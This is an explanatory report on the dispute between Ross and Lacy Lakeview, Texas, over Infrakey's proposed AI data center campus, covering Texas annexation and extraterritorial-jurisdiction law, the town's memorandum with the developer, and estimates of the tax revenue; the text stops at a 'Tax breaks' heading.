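# The dispute between Ross and Lacy Lakeview, Texas, over a $10 billion AI data center

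## What is planned beside Ross, and who is involved?

Infrakey, a data center developer formed in 2025, wants to build a $10 billion AI campus on about 520 acres of farmland beside Ross, Texas, a town of some 200 people north of Waco. The land is unincorporated, meaning it is in McLennan County but outside any city's limits. Lacy Lakeview, a larger town about seven miles south, is trying to annex the site, or bring it within its city limits, so that it can tax and regulate whatever is built there.

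The mayors of the two towns disagree about the project. Goldman (2026) reported that Lacy Lakeview stood to collect up to $50 million a year in taxes, while Ross, right next to the site, had no way to stop or shape the project. The article, *Two mayors, one $10 billion AI data center, and a growing divide*, appeared in Fortune on 16 June 2026 as part of *When AI Comes to Town*, a series on similar projects in Arizona, Louisiana, Michigan and Texas.

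### What an AI data center is, and why it goes in a field

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. An AI data center holds chips that train AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and run them for users. The chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so the building needs a large power supply and extensive cooling. The industry calls the largest sites "hyperscale" because they serve the hyperscalers, the few biggest cloud and AI companies.

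Developers choose sites for data centers largely based on access to power. A big campus can use as much electricity as a city, and building near an existing high-voltage transmission line may avoid a wait of years for a new one. A campus also needs hundreds of connected acres. Both needs favor rural land, which also appeals to developers in Texas because counties there generally cannot adopt zoning, the rules on what can be built where.

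Infrakey's chief executive, Braham Singh, previously ran BDx, which builds data centers in Asia. He saw a power shortage in Singapore push construction into surrounding regions. In an interview for New Project Media's *InfraKey targets 300 MW energization by 2027 for Texas data center campus*, Singh compared those regions with the land between Austin and Dallas, where Waco lies, saying, "This is where the power is."

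Infrakey buys land, arranges power and water, and looks for a tenant. It does not make AI or sell computing. The trade calls this speculative development, meaning that the developer takes on the site before finding a customer. Sujeeth Draksharam, the company's spokesperson, told Goldman that the founders came from real estate and had been scouting sites since 2022, before the boom in generative AI drove up demand for such land. Singh told New Project Media that Infrakey had not decided whether to hand tenants finished data centers or "powered shells", which are buildings with an electricity connection that the tenant fits out.

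### The site and the plan

The site runs along North Katy Road, west of the unincorporated community of Elm Mott. Transmission lines already cross the site. About 200 homes stand near its edges, in Ross and Elm Mott, on lots of a few acres to 40 acres. When Goldman visited in March 2026, cows were still grazing there because the new owners were leasing the fields to local farmers until construction began.

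Most reports give the site's size as 520 acres. The most exact figure is 521.759 acres, from a petition that Infrakey filed with Waco in April 2026, according to KXXV's *Lacy Lakeview moves forward with data center plans*. *‘We knew nothing about it’*, an article in the Baylor Lariat, the student newspaper of Waco's Baylor University, gives 526. The site's distance from Ross matters more to the argument than these small differences. Texas Scorecard's *Despite protest, Lacy Lakeview officials embrace proposed data center* puts the site roughly a mile outside Ross, whereas Goldman and the Lariat put it next door. Some farmland in Ross borders the site, so the mile is presumably measured from the middle of town.

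Infrakey's master plan, as Texas Scorecard describes it, shows 21 data center buildings. The company and Lacy Lakeview call the project the Lacy Lakeview Data District, or L2D2. Their joint announcement, reproduced in Pacific Telecommunications Council's *Infrakey DC Parks partners with City of Lacy Lakeview* (2026), gives a planned capacity of 925 megawatts. The first phase would provide 300 megawatts in two equal parts, the second by 2027. A new substation would connect the campus to the Texas grid, batteries on site would store power, and treated wastewater would cool the data centers.

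The master plan has also included a gas-fired power plant, though it is unclear whether it still does. The Waco Bridge, a nonprofit newsroom, found the plant in Infrakey's online material in November 2025. *Talks underway for $10 billion data center and power plant*, the Bridge article as reprinted by the local public radio station KWBU, reports that the 1.2-gigawatt plant could supply about 300,000 homes and would be larger than any power plant now running in McLennan County. In December 2025 Wilson and Draksharam were still discussing it as a later stage. But Singh told New Project Media, in an undated interview, that he had "no immediate plans" for gas power on the site, and the publication described the 1.2-gigawatt proposal as scrapped.

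The $10 billion figure is also uncertain. Local reporters, Fortune and the project's backers all use it, but the announcement in Pacific Telecommunications Council mentions investments of "$2B+" at full build. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*, an entry in the research group's catalog of large AI data centers, puts a working seven-building campus in Denton, Texas, at $9.9 billion for 262 megawatts of computing equipment. Infrakey's campus would have about three and a half times that power for about the same money. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI counts only the power that the computers use and Infrakey's 925 megawatts appears to cover the whole campus. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that neither of the project's two figures includes everything in a finished AI data center. The chips are the most likely omission, since a tenant could bring its own.

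### Ross, Lacy Lakeview and Waco

Waco is the main city of McLennan County, and the other places in the dispute lie north of it. The nearest is Lacy Lakeview, a suburb about five miles from downtown Waco. Its population is 7,000, 7,500 or 8,000, depending on the report. Elm Mott and Ross are farther north, past open country.

Ross has about 200 residents according to Goldman and 250 according to the Lariat. It has no police force or sewers, and volunteers fight its fires. It also has no taxing authority, so the town government would collect no property tax from a neighboring campus.

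Lacy Lakeview is about seven miles from the site. To annex the land, the town would have to connect the site to its existing limits with a strip of other people's property about three miles long. Coverage of the dispute gives both distances, apparently measuring the seven miles from the town itself and the three from the nearest point on its boundary.

Fortune's subheading describes a megaproject landing next to a town, Ross, with "no authority to stop or shape it". Jaska told the Lariat that a second attorney had reviewed the matter and saw nothing more the town could do. Lacy Lakeview has no authority over the site yet either, but it would gain some by annexing it. Waco already has some because the land is in its extraterritorial jurisdiction, a belt of unincorporated land around a Texas city where the city has certain powers, such as control over how owners subdivide property. Waco also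 owns the regional sewer system that the cooling plan depends on.

### The two mayors and the other people in the dispute

Jim Jaska, a former teacher and coach, has been mayor of Ross for four decades. He was 80 when the Fortune article appeared. He started raking and baling hay on the site when he was 10. His family has leased the land for more than half a century but never owned it. His oldest son farms about 300 acres of it, and a cousin keeps cattle there. Jaska told the Lariat that the sellers were so many generations removed that they "had no tie to the land".

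Charles Wilson, 65, is the mayor of Lacy Lakeview. Jaska coached him in football and baseball at Connally Junior High, according to Goldman (the Lariat says high school), and remembers him as a "hard worker, decent athlete, good kid". Wilson's mother worked with Jaska for years in the local schools, and both men have ancestors buried in the same cemetery in Ross. Wilson served overseas in the CIA before returning home. He sees the campus as a way to pay to fix his town's failing sewers and roads, and he thinks someone will develop the land whatever Ross wants. Jaska says he doesn't object to data centers in general but thinks there are better places for this one.

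Jaska told Goldman that he would leave office in November 2026. Who succeeded him is unclear.

Four other people come up repeatedly:

- Sara Mynarcik, 68, leads the opposition. She inherited farmland in Ross that borders the site (79 acres in Fortune, 85 in the Lariat, which calls her Mynarcik-Lenart), and her son raises cattle on it.
- Sujeeth Draksharam is an engineer who speaks for Infrakey and handles its dealings with local governments.
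- Pat Curry, a Republican, represented the greater Waco area, including both towns, in the Texas House when Fortune interviewed him. He says he is "not anti-data-center" but doubts that this project is real.
- Amy Gage ran for the Lacy Lakeview city council to protest the plan, and won a seat in May 2026.

### How the plan became public

Lacy Lakeview had been in contact with Infrakey since April 2025, according to records cited by the Lariat. People who live around the site learned of the project about seven months later from Sam Shaw, a journalist reporting for the Waco Bridge. Shaw interviewed residents and business owners along the boundary in November 2025, and nearly all of them were shocked. They had not known what the survey stakes in the fields were for. "That's a bombshell, man," said Bob Beechner, a retired Waco firefighter who lives a quarter of a mile away. Jared Cronin, who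 owns the property next to the site and volunteers with the Ross fire department, had not heard of it either. Jaska and his town also found out when the Bridge's reporter contacted people in Ross.

The version of Shaw's article that KWBU reprinted also described marketing material, since deleted, in which Infrakey urged the county to use its permitting powers to get the campus built in 18 months. Scott Felton, then the county judge (the head of county government in Texas), said that someone would have to study the water use and air pollution first. Wilson told the Bridge that talks were at a very early phase. He had no plans for a public session on the project, and said anyone could attend the council's meetings or watch them online.

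Waco's administrators were no better informed. The Texas Tribune reported in May 2026 that Ryan Holt, by then the city manager, had first read about the project in the Bridge. Officials from Lacy Lakeview did not meet with his team until January. Bradley Ford, the city manager at the time, attended the Lacy Lakeview council meeting in December 2025 and said afterward that Waco should have been included much earlier in discussions of a project this large. According to KWBU (2025), he called Waco's absence from the discussions "highly unusual".

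Wilson disagrees. He told the Tribune that Waco came into the project "at about the right time" and that everyone he could think of who needed to know had had several calls or lunches. Draksharam called the criticism of Infrakey's lack of engagement "a fair comment". Seven months of private talks is not unusual, since developers often keep quiet while they assemble land and power. The usual worry is that publicity will drive up the price of the site. But by the Bridge's account, Infrakey already owned the farmland by June 2025, so that worry no longer applied to those 520 acres when the neighbors found out.

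The date of that purchase is uncertain. Goldman and the Bridge both report that Infrakey bought the land in the summer of 2025. Baxtel's *Infrakey*, a trade directory entry, lists companies affiliated with Infrakey as buying it in December 2024 and January 2025. If the directory is right, Infrakey chose the site before its first recorded contact with Lacy Lakeview. The timeline below follows the Bridge, which reported closer to the events.

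### Timeline

- April 2025: Lacy Lakeview and Infrakey are in contact, the earliest date in the records that the Lariat cites.
- June 2025: Infrakey buys the farmland, and the Lacy Lakeview council signs a first memorandum of understanding (a written statement of what two parties intend), according to KWBU.
- November 2025: The Waco Bridge breaks the story.
- 9 December 2025: The council votes 6–1 for a nonbinding memorandum with Infrakey, as reported in KWBU's *Water, power, politics* (2025).
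- 20 January 2026: Singh and Wilson sign an agreement on the data district at a telecommunications conference in Honolulu.
- 7 April 2026: Infrakey petitions Waco to release the site from its extraterritorial jurisdiction.
- 2 May 2026: Lacy Lakeview voters elect Gage to the council.
- 16 June 2026: Fortune publishes Goldman's article on the two mayors.
- 4 November 2026: Foxhall (2026), in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, reports that Gina Hinojosa, the newly elected governor, wants a moratorium on data centers until the Legislature meets in January.
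- 3 December 2026: CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power and runs the Denton campus, announces plans to move into the data district, according to Delahunty (2026), in *CoreWeave announces plans to move into Lacy Lakeview Data District*.

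## Why can Lacy Lakeview claim the land when Ross cannot stop it?

Texas law leaves the choice of city largely to the landowner. Infrakey owns the site and wants it in Lacy Lakeview, so Lacy Lakeview has a legal way to annex it, though the route is long and other landowners and perhaps Waco could block it. Ross is next door and would need no corridor, but it can't annex land whose owner hasn't asked to join.

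Most of the rules are in two chapters of the Texas Local Government Code. *Chapter 42. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction of Municipalities* covers the belts of land around cities, and *Chapter 43. Municipal Annexation* covers how cities bring land inside their limits.

### What a county can regulate

As long as the site is outside any city's limits, McLennan County is its main local government. Texas counties generally can't zone land because they have only the powers the Legislature has given them. Robert Paterson, who teaches land-use planning at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the state has always seen counties as "rural toddlers that can't be trusted with full powers".

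Garcia (2026) reports in *Can local gov push pause on data centers?* that counties can still restrict the use of county roads and issue permits for septic systems. Jeff Snowden, a consultant who negotiates tax abatements, told Garcia that any other safeguard would have to come through an abatement, in which the county waives part of a property's taxes for some years in return for conditions on the developer. Bosque County, northwest of Waco, used one to make the data center company CyrusOne repair any roads its construction damaged. The deal also favored local suppliers and workers. Snowden said such agreements could also cover noise, light and the distance between buildings and neighbors.

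This kind of bargaining works only if the developer wants the tax break. Snowden knew of no data center that had gone ahead without one, but a developer that did would not have to make the county any of those promises. Opponents around Ross have asked McLennan County to refuse Infrakey any tax abatement, which The Baylor Lariat described as their only legal option apart from raising public awareness. A refusal would make the project less profitable, but the county would also lose its best chance to attach conditions to it.

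Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, has tried to go further. Its commissioners revoked their approval of plans for an 862-acre campus after a local water utility turned down the developer's request for water. The developer sued, arguing that the county could not reject a project over water. Hood County was in a stronger position than most counties because a 1999 state law gives it special powers to protect the watershed that feeds Lake Granbury, but another developer argued that it had no right even to ask for a plan. The lawsuits were still pending when the Tribune reported on them in 2026. County moratoriums have also met the objection that counties lack the authority.

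Wilson is broadly right that an owner of unincorporated land can build almost anything on it. "They could put a 50,000-head pig farm on that thing," he told Goldman. A pig farm or a gas plant would still need to meet state and federal environmental rules, but the county couldn't reject either because of its location.

### What a city gains by annexing

One benefit of annexation is that the city can tax the land once it is inside the city's limits. Under Chapter 42, a city can't tax land merely because it is in its extraterritorial jurisdiction (ETJ). The City of Waco's *Annexation*, a guide for property owners, says that the county appraisal district applies a city's tax rate to property within its limits on 1 January. If Lacy Lakeview annexed the site in February 2027, it would presumably collect no property tax on it for that year.

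Annexation also gives a city control over what the owner builds. Calvin Hodde, Lacy Lakeview's city manager, wrote to KXXV that the site currently had no restrictions. He said that with annexation, the city could set requirements for noise, height, lighting, landscaping and setbacks (the distances between buildings and the property's edges).

That control might be weaker than Hodde suggested. Under Chapter 43, as it stood in 2024, a city can't use annexation to ban a use that was already planned for the land if two conditions are met:

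- The owner planned the use more than 90 days before the annexation took effect.
- The use needed a government permit, and the owner filed a complete application for the first such permit before the city began annexation proceedings.

If Infrakey applied for its permits early enough, Lacy Lakeview could annex the site but couldn't forbid a data center there. The city could still enforce rules on nuisances, flood control and hazardous substances. Those exceptions would probably cover loud cooling fans and the runoff into White Rock Creek that Mynarcik worries about. It's less clear whether the city could enforce rules on height or landscaping, since the section protects the use of the land and contains nothing about the design of the buildings. Lacy Lakeview would probably get its firmest controls by writing them into a contract before annexing, while Infrakey still needed the city's cooperation.

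Annexation also obliges a city to provide services. Waco's guide lists police and fire protection, garbage collection and road maintenance among the services the city must provide within 60 days of annexing land. Lacy Lakeview would presumably have similar duties at a site about seven miles from town, unless Infrakey agreed to other terms.

### How Texas divides the land around its cities

A city can annex land only within its own extraterritorial jurisdiction (ETJ), unless the city owns the land. Much of the dispute is therefore about where the ETJ boundaries lie.

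Zech (2022), in a paper for Texas city attorneys, traces ETJs to the Municipal Annexation Act of 1963. The width of the belt depends on the city's population:

| City's population | Width of the ETJ | City in this dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 | Half a mile | Ross |
| 5,000 to 24,999 | 1 mile | Lacy Lakeview |
| 25,000 to 49,999 | 2 miles | None |
| 50,000 to 99,999 | 3.5 miles | None |
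| 100,000 or more | 5 miles | Waco |

A belt can grow beyond its starting width when its city annexes land or gains people, or when landowners ask to join it. It can't grow into another city's belt, except through annexation if the two cities have agreed in writing. Where belts already overlapped in August 1963, the cities could divide the land between them or ask a court to do so. The court had to split it largely by population, giving each city at least a tenth.

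These rules favor large cities, whose wide ETJs can hem in nearby small towns. They probably explain how farmland beside Ross came to be in Waco's ETJ, although the history of that boundary is unclear.

Waco's ETJ never gave it much power over the site. A city can't zone land in its ETJ or fine people there for breaking its subdivision rules. Under Section 212.003 of the Texas Local Government Code, it has to ask a district court to order them to stop. More importantly, as long as the site stayed in Waco's ETJ, neither Lacy Lakeview nor any other city could annex it without Waco's agreement.

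### Infrakey's petition to leave Waco's ETJ

When the project became public in November 2025, The Texas Tribune expected Lacy Lakeview to need a deal with Waco for that reason. Infrakey soon indicated that it planned instead to use a recent state law to take the site out of Waco's extraterritorial jurisdiction, according to KWBU's *Tensions high with neighbors, city of Waco* (2025).

Senate Bill 2038, which took effect in September 2023 and is now part of Chapter 42, lets landowners or residents remove land from a city's ETJ by petition, without the city's consent. The petition must include a map and a description of the boundaries. It must also be signed by more than half of the registered voters in the area, or by owners who hold most of the land by value. A company that owns the whole area can meet the signature requirement on its own.

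Infrakey filed its petition on 7 April 2026. Clint Peters, Waco's director of development services, told KXXV that the city would check the ownership, acreage and description of the land, and that none of the law's exceptions applied, such as the one for land within five miles of a military training base. If everything was in order, the city had no discretion. It didn't need to hold a hearing or a council vote, and Infrakey didn't have to tell the city what it planned to build.

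Waco had 45 days from 7 April, until 22 May, to act. If a city does nothing, the land leaves its ETJ automatically on the 45th day or at the council's first meeting after the 30th day, whichever is later. The site should therefore have left Waco's ETJ by about 22 May, unless the city found a defect in the petition or an exception that applied.

No news report appears to have confirmed the release. Goldman's article, published more than three weeks after the deadline, described the obstacles to annexation without mentioning it, and Delahunty was still calling the data district "proposed" on 3 December. The release is still likely, because the law leaves little room for a refusal.

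The Real Deal's *Texas opt out law reshapes suburban development rush* (2025) reported that landowners across Texas had filed thousands of petitions like this one, and that Fort Worth alone had received requests covering nearly 5,000 acres. Officials there worried about a "Swiss cheese" pattern of development. Grand Prairie sued over the law, but its case was dismissed in spring 2025.

A landowner near Fort Worth chose to join the small city of Willow Park because it had sewer capacity ready. Infrakey chose Lacy Lakeview even though the city's main sewer is nearly full. Infrakey wants to treat sewage and use it for cooling, which would give the city the taker it wants for its sewage.

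### The corridor to Lacy Lakeview

If the site left Waco's extraterritorial jurisdiction (ETJ), it would be in no city's ETJ, not even Lacy Lakeview's. *Section 242.001* of the Texas Local Government Code generally bars cities from regulating subdivision on such land, so for a time the site would have even less local regulation than before.

Under Senate Bill 2038, no city can then take the land into its limits or its ETJ unless the owner asks. Infrakey can ask Lacy Lakeview, but its land would still be some distance from the city. The law measures that distance from the city's boundary, so the relevant distance is three miles, not seven. Lacy Lakeview's ETJ should normally extend one mile from the boundary, which would leave a gap of roughly two miles between the ETJ and the land.

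Lacy Lakeview could close the gap by annexing a continuous strip of land, moving its ETJ outward with each annexation. Since 2023, though, an annexation has extended a city's ETJ only over land whose owners request it. The city could also extend its ETJ without annexing first, again at the owners' request, as long as each new piece touched the existing ETJ. Both methods require a series of adjoining landowners to agree.

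The Waco Bridge's *Lacy Lakeview needs Waco's help to realize its data center dreams* described the three-mile corridor as 1,000 feet wide, running through "a mosaic of private property". Goldman wrote of a single private property, but the Bridge's description seems more likely for a strip that long. The corridor would cover about 364 acres. Together with the site, it would add nearly 900 acres to a city that covers roughly 2,700, according to Texas Scorecard, an increase of about a third.

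Some of the corridor may also be in Waco's ETJ. If so, that land would have to be removed from the ETJ before Lacy Lakeview could take it, unless Waco agreed to a transfer. Owners of most of the land by value could petition to remove a whole stretch, including parcels whose owners hadn't signed. But the law requires a new request from the owners before another city can bring the land in, so the same majority probably couldn't force an unwilling neighbor into Lacy Lakeview.

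Texas cities can annex some land without every owner's consent. Under *§ 43.0691. Authority to Annex* of the Texas Local Government Code, a city can annex an area of 200 or more people if a majority of those voting there approve. If the area's registered voters don't own more than half of the land, more than half of the landowners must also sign a petition. Three miles of farmland probably doesn't have 200 residents. Texas has a similar majority rule for less populated areas, but it only covers land already in the annexing city's ETJ, so it would help little beyond the first mile.

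#### Does the corridor really have to be 1,000 feet wide?

Hodde told KXXV that the law required a width of at least 1,000 feet, and the Bridge reported the same. Chapter 43 sets that minimum, including for strips that follow a road or a creek, but it exempts annexations that the owners begin by written petition. The width rule is also in a part of the chapter that covers only certain annexations exempt from the usual consent procedures.

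On a plain reading, then, Lacy Lakeview could annex a narrower strip if the landowners were willing, and it might need fewer owners to agree. Waco's guide also lists a yearly limit on annexation, normally 10% of a city's existing area, or about 270 acres for Lacy Lakeview. That limit would be a serious problem if it applied, but it probably has the same kind of exemption for land whose owners ask to join.

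A narrow strip could still be disputed. After Willow Park annexed 10 acres of highway right-of-way, attorneys for Fort Worth and the nearby city of Aledo accused it of overstepping, according to The Real Deal. Hodde may be planning for the version of the corridor that would be hardest to challenge.

Chapter 43 has another possible shortcut, which may suit farmers. Before a city annexes land that the county appraises as farmland, it must offer the owner an agreement that keeps the land in the ETJ and outside the city limits. If the owner accepts, the law treats land on the far side of that property as if it touched the city. In principle, a row of farms could link Lacy Lakeview to the site without becoming part of the city, but the farms would first have to be in Lacy Lakeview's ETJ, and their owners would have to sign. There is no sign that the city has tried this.

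#### Has anyone along the route agreed?

No published report names a landowner who has agreed to join Lacy Lakeview. After the April petition, Hodde told KXXV that the city had no timeline for annexation and that "several issues" remained. In June, Wilson told Goldman that annexation would take time and effort, "but it's not impossible."

Curry doubted that it could, telling The Waco Bridge that a city couldn't just "jump out there" to land that didn't touch its limits. He is right that Lacy Lakeview can't annex the site without land connecting it to the city, which the corridor is meant to provide. A farmer on the route has more power over the annexation than the mayor of Ross, because one refusal in a bad spot could force the city to find a longer way around, through the land of people who may also refuse.

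### Waco's remaining say

Senate Bill 2038 took away Waco's power to keep the site in its ETJ, but Waco may still have a say in the decision. Goldman reported that Lacy Lakeview's existing water and sewer agreement with Waco means the city "may need Waco's written permission" to annex property outside its current limits.

If the agreement requires permission, Waco would have a veto that Infrakey's petition couldn't remove, because the petition concerns Waco's powers as a neighboring city and the veto would come from a contract that Lacy Lakeview signed. The requirement would also apply to the corridor, so the consent of every landowner on the route wouldn't be enough.

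Goldman's "may" leaves the point open, and neither city seems to have settled it publicly. Waco also controls the water and sewer service the project depends on, so it has leverage whatever the agreement requires. Curry went further, telling the Bridge that Lacy Lakeview "can't do anything out there" without Waco.

### Where this leaves Ross

Texas lets a city adopt its own charter only once it has more than 5,000 residents. Ross is far below that, so it must be a general-law city, one that has only the powers that state law grants it. (General-law cities come in three types, and it's unclear which type Ross is.)

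Goldman didn't explain why Ross has no taxing authority. Texas generally allows small cities to levy property taxes within limits, so Ross, which has few services to pay for, has probably never adopted one. Either way, Ross couldn't tax the data center, because a town can't collect property tax on land outside its boundaries.

Although the site borders farmland in Ross, Ross couldn't annex it while it was in Waco's extraterritorial jurisdiction (ETJ). If the land has since left Waco's ETJ, the part within half a mile of Ross doesn't automatically join Ross's ETJ, because Senate Bill 2038 requires the owner's request "notwithstanding any other law". Infrakey would have to choose Ross, and it has made its agreements with Lacy Lakeview.

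The unincorporated neighbors also couldn't easily form their own city to take control of the site. Under Chapter 42, residents of a city's ETJ need that city's consent to incorporate. To get around a refusal, most of the area's voters and the owners of at least half its land must petition the city, then wait up to six months. A new city still couldn't include land that had left Waco's ETJ unless the landowner asked.

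KWBU pointed out that many opponents live in Ross or on unincorporated land, so they can't vote in elections in Lacy Lakeview, the city making the decisions. They can speak at its council meetings, but at the December 2025 meeting the council voted before hearing from them.

In March 2026, three weeks before Infrakey filed its petition, Jaska told The Baylor Lariat that the second attorney had said Ross could do nothing more. Under this reading of the law, that advice seems sound about the town government's own powers. But Waco, Lacy Lakeview's council and the owners along the corridor may each be able to stop the annexation, and Ross can try to persuade them.

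Stopping the annexation wouldn't necessarily stop the data center. Infrakey would still own unincorporated land that the county can't zone. It would need water, power and permits, but it wouldn't need to belong to a city. Wilson uses this point to argue for annexation, and it's a fair one. Without annexation, Ross could still have the data center nearby, under fewer rules, and Lacy Lakeview would get no property tax from it.

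### How common the situation is

More Texas towns may soon be in Ross's position. The Texas Tribune counted 335 existing data centers in the state in 2026 and at least 248 more planned. Nearly half of the planned ones are on unincorporated land, compared with 12% of those operating.

Some of the planned sites may not stay unincorporated. In Hood County, where developers have proposed eight data centers covering more than 7,600 acres, the city of Granbury has already annexed the site of one. A city spokesperson told the Tribune that Granbury hadn't yet received any development plans for it.

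## What has Lacy Lakeview agreed to, and what would it gain?

Lacy Lakeview has signed a nonbinding memorandum of understanding (MOU) stating that it intends to annex Infrakey's site, supply it with water and help the company get permits. The town hasn't committed to any final approval. If it annexed the site and Infrakey built the whole campus, the new property tax could be several times what the town now raises from all its taxes. But the commonly cited estimate of $50 million a year comes from the company, and it could be far too high or, for a few years, too low.

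### The town's finances

Wilson traces the deal to a sewer problem. He told Goldman that the town discovered around mid-2025 that its 15-inch sewer main was "basically full". (If this problem led to the first contact with Infrakey, the town must have discovered it by April.) Engineers estimated that more capacity would cost roughly $18 million. Town leaders asked state and county officials for help, and one of the staffers gave the leaders' number to Infrakey, which was then exploring the use of treated wastewater for cooling.

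The town can't easily pay for the $18 million sewer work itself. The Waco Bridge puts the town's tax revenue at $6.5 million a year, so the work would take nearly three years of taxes. Borrowing the money over 20 years at, say, 4.5% interest would cost about $1.4 million a year, or around $185 per resident.

The sewer main is one of many things the town needs to fix or replace. Most of its infrastructure is more than 50 years old, and Jim Wallingsford, the public works director, told the Bridge that pipes and pumps typically last about 50 years. One water tower needs $1 million of work. The pumps at one station leak even when they aren't running, and the town's dump trucks are 25 years old. Wallingsford said all 30 miles of the town's streets need repaving, and he considers about 15 streets critical.

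Voters approved a $9.5 million bond in 2024 to repair some of the roads and the pipes under them. The town's own crews grind up the old pavement and reuse it to save money. Wallingsford said a city should ideally set aside 2% of a system's cost each year to replace it, but he had never worked for one that did. He thinks the town needs new development, or its existing taxpayers and utility customers will have to pay for the repairs.

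### What the memorandum contains

The MOU is nearly 10 pages long, according to KXXV's *'We don't want this'*. Goldman, KWBU and Texas Scorecard have each reported parts of it. The main terms are:

- Lacy Lakeview would try to annex the 520 acres and would provide water, in volumes that the MOU puts at up to 16 million gallons a day.
- Infrakey would be the town's exclusive development partner for 12 months while the two sides studied feasibility and financing.
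- The town would support the company's permit applications and act as "municipal sponsor" for its water, wastewater and cooling systems.
- Infrakey and affiliated utility companies might get long-term rights to run the power, water, cooling and other systems.
- The project would include a 1.2-gigawatt gas plant and the equipment to connect the campus to the Texas grid.
- The two sides would aim for "measurable sustainability outcomes", including better energy efficiency, more reuse of water and lower carbon intensity.

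Texas Scorecard quotes the MOU as applying the sponsorship term to state and federal permitting and to "rate recognition", which presumably means getting regulators to accept what the utility systems charge. A private developer may get such approvals more easily with a city's backing, but Lacy Lakeview could end up answerable for systems that someone else runs.

Gage told Goldman that she started paying attention when she saw that the town could be committing to a 50-year term, which she called "extreme". The document is nonbinding, so the term would presumably apply to later contracts, which the council would have to approve. Her worry is still reasonable, because Infrakey has existed only since 2025 and whoever held the utility rights could keep them long after the first computers were obsolete.

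Jonathan Olvera, another council member, said the MOU only let the council "kick the tires", which is a fair account of its legal effect. But the town has already begun to act on the MOU. On 13 January 2026, the council passed a resolution to consider annexing property at a landowner's request, according to Texas Scorecard.

### The vote, the signing and the 12 months

The Texas Tribune reported that the council signed a first memorandum of understanding in June 2025, the month Infrakey bought the land. The memorandum's terms are unclear. Olvera joined the council around that time and first heard of the project in July.

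The council approved the current MOU on 9 December 2025 by six votes to one. KWBU reported that the vote took about two minutes and that no member commented. Cody Daniel, who had recently joined the council, voted against it. Twelve people then spoke against the project and one spoke in favor. Wilson closed the meeting by listing needs the town couldn't afford, including sewer lines, streets and a new fire engine. He said walking away from the project would be "the most irresponsible thing we could do".

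The document that Wilson and Singh signed in Honolulu on 20 January 2026 was the MOU that the council had approved in December, according to Texas Scorecard, and not a third agreement. The two sides used the occasion to promote the project, as the headline of The Waco Bridge's *Lacy Lakeview, Infrakey pitch their data center project at global tech summit* indicates. The announcement carried by PTC, the telecommunications council that held the conference, described a district that "integrates Infrakey land into city jurisdiction for fast approvals". At that point the town had annexed nothing, and Infrakey didn't petition to leave Waco's extraterritorial jurisdiction until 11 weeks later.

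The 12-month exclusivity period probably hadn't ended by 5 December 2026. It would end on 9 December 2026 if it started with the council's vote, or on 20 January 2027 if it started with the signing. Neither side appears to have announced an extension.

If the exclusivity lapsed, Lacy Lakeview could talk to other developers, but none of them could build on Infrakey's land without buying or leasing it. The council's vote on any binding contract will matter more, and the 6–1 result is a poor guide to how that vote would go. The Texas Tribune reported that Richard Lednicky, an incumbent and the only candidate to support the project openly, lost his seat in the May election that brought Gage onto the council. Olvera told Goldman he was undecided.

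### Where the $50 million comes from

The Texas Tribune attributes the $50 million estimate to company officials. The tax base behind that estimate appears in Lacy Lakeview's own documents, which Texas Scorecard quotes as promising "more than $10 billion in taxable property value" when the campus is complete.

Texas cities set property tax rates per $100 of taxable value. To collect $50 million on $10 billion, a city would need a rate of 50 cents per $100, or 0.5%.

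News reports on the project don't give Lacy Lakeview's actual property tax rate, but the town's other figures put an upper limit on it. The town's taxable property was worth $649 million in November 2025, according to the Tribune. If all $6.5 million of the town's tax revenue came from that property, the rate would be about $1 per $100 of value. The rate is presumably lower, because Texas cities normally collect sales tax as well. If property tax supplied half of the revenue, the rate would be about 50 cents, so the company's arithmetic is at least plausible.

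It's unclear whether the $50 million would be new money or the town's total tax revenue. The Bridge describes tax revenue rising from $6.5 million to $50 million, a gain of $43.5 million. Olvera spoke of $50 million "to add" to the budget.

The $10 billion figure is a bigger uncertainty. The county appraisal district may not appraise a campus at what the developer spends on it, and Texas owners can contest their appraisals each year. Developers' own estimates also vary widely. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one company told Hood County commissioners it could add between $5 billion and $20 billion to the tax base.

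Local officials planned to check Infrakey's claims. In November 2025 Scott Felton, then the county judge, told the Bridge that the company was sending more details to the Waco-McLennan County Economic Development Corporation, a public body that pays incentives to industry. Felton, who sat on its board, said the board needed to be sure that Infrakey could finance the project. Curry later complained to Goldman that the company had promoted the plan and sought investors without first going through the usual local vetting. The corporation doesn't seem to have published an assessment.

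### How much the figure could change

The table shows what the town would collect at 50 cents per $100 under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Taxable value | City tax per year |
|---|---|---|
| The company's estimate is right | $10 billion | $50 million |
| The value is half the estimate | $5 billion | $25 million |
| Infrakey builds only the first 300 of 925 megawatts | $3.2 billion | $16 million |
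| The value is the $2 billion in the Honolulu announcement | $2 billion | $10 million |
| $6 billion of the value is servers, and they have lost all of it | $4 billion | $20 million |
| The town waives half of the tax | $10 billion | $25 million |
| The town never annexes the site | None in the town | Nothing |

#### Servers that lose value

Buildings and substations last for decades, but AI chips lose value quickly as better ones come out. If servers made up $6 billion of the $10 billion and lost a fifth of their original value each year, while everything else held its value, the town's tax revenue from the data center would fall by $6 million a year, from $50 million in the first year to $20 million in the sixth. Revenue would rise again if a tenant replaced its servers, so it would probably rise and fall with each generation of chips. The council could raise the tax rate when revenue fell,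 within state limits, but homeowners would have to pay the higher rate too.

The estimate could also be too low, because the $10 billion probably leaves out the chips. It works out at about $10.8 million per megawatt, compared with about $38 million at CoreWeave's Denton campus on Epoch AI's figures, which include them. Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios*, an entry for another CoreWeave campus in Texas, gives the same ratio: $5 billion for 132 megawatts now, and a projected $20 billion for 528 megawatts in early 2029. (The match isn't strong independent confirmation, because Epoch AI probably used similar assumptions for both.)

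At that price, the first 300 megawatts beside Ross could cost about $11 billion once a tenant had filled the buildings, or somewhat less because cooling would use some of the power. Delahunty reported on 3 December that CoreWeave was planning to move in. CoreWeave owns the chips at both Denton and Helios, and if it also brought its own chips here, it would presumably owe the tax on them. The town might then collect more than $50 million for a few years, though most of the extra value would be in the equipment that loses value fastest.

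#### Tax breaks

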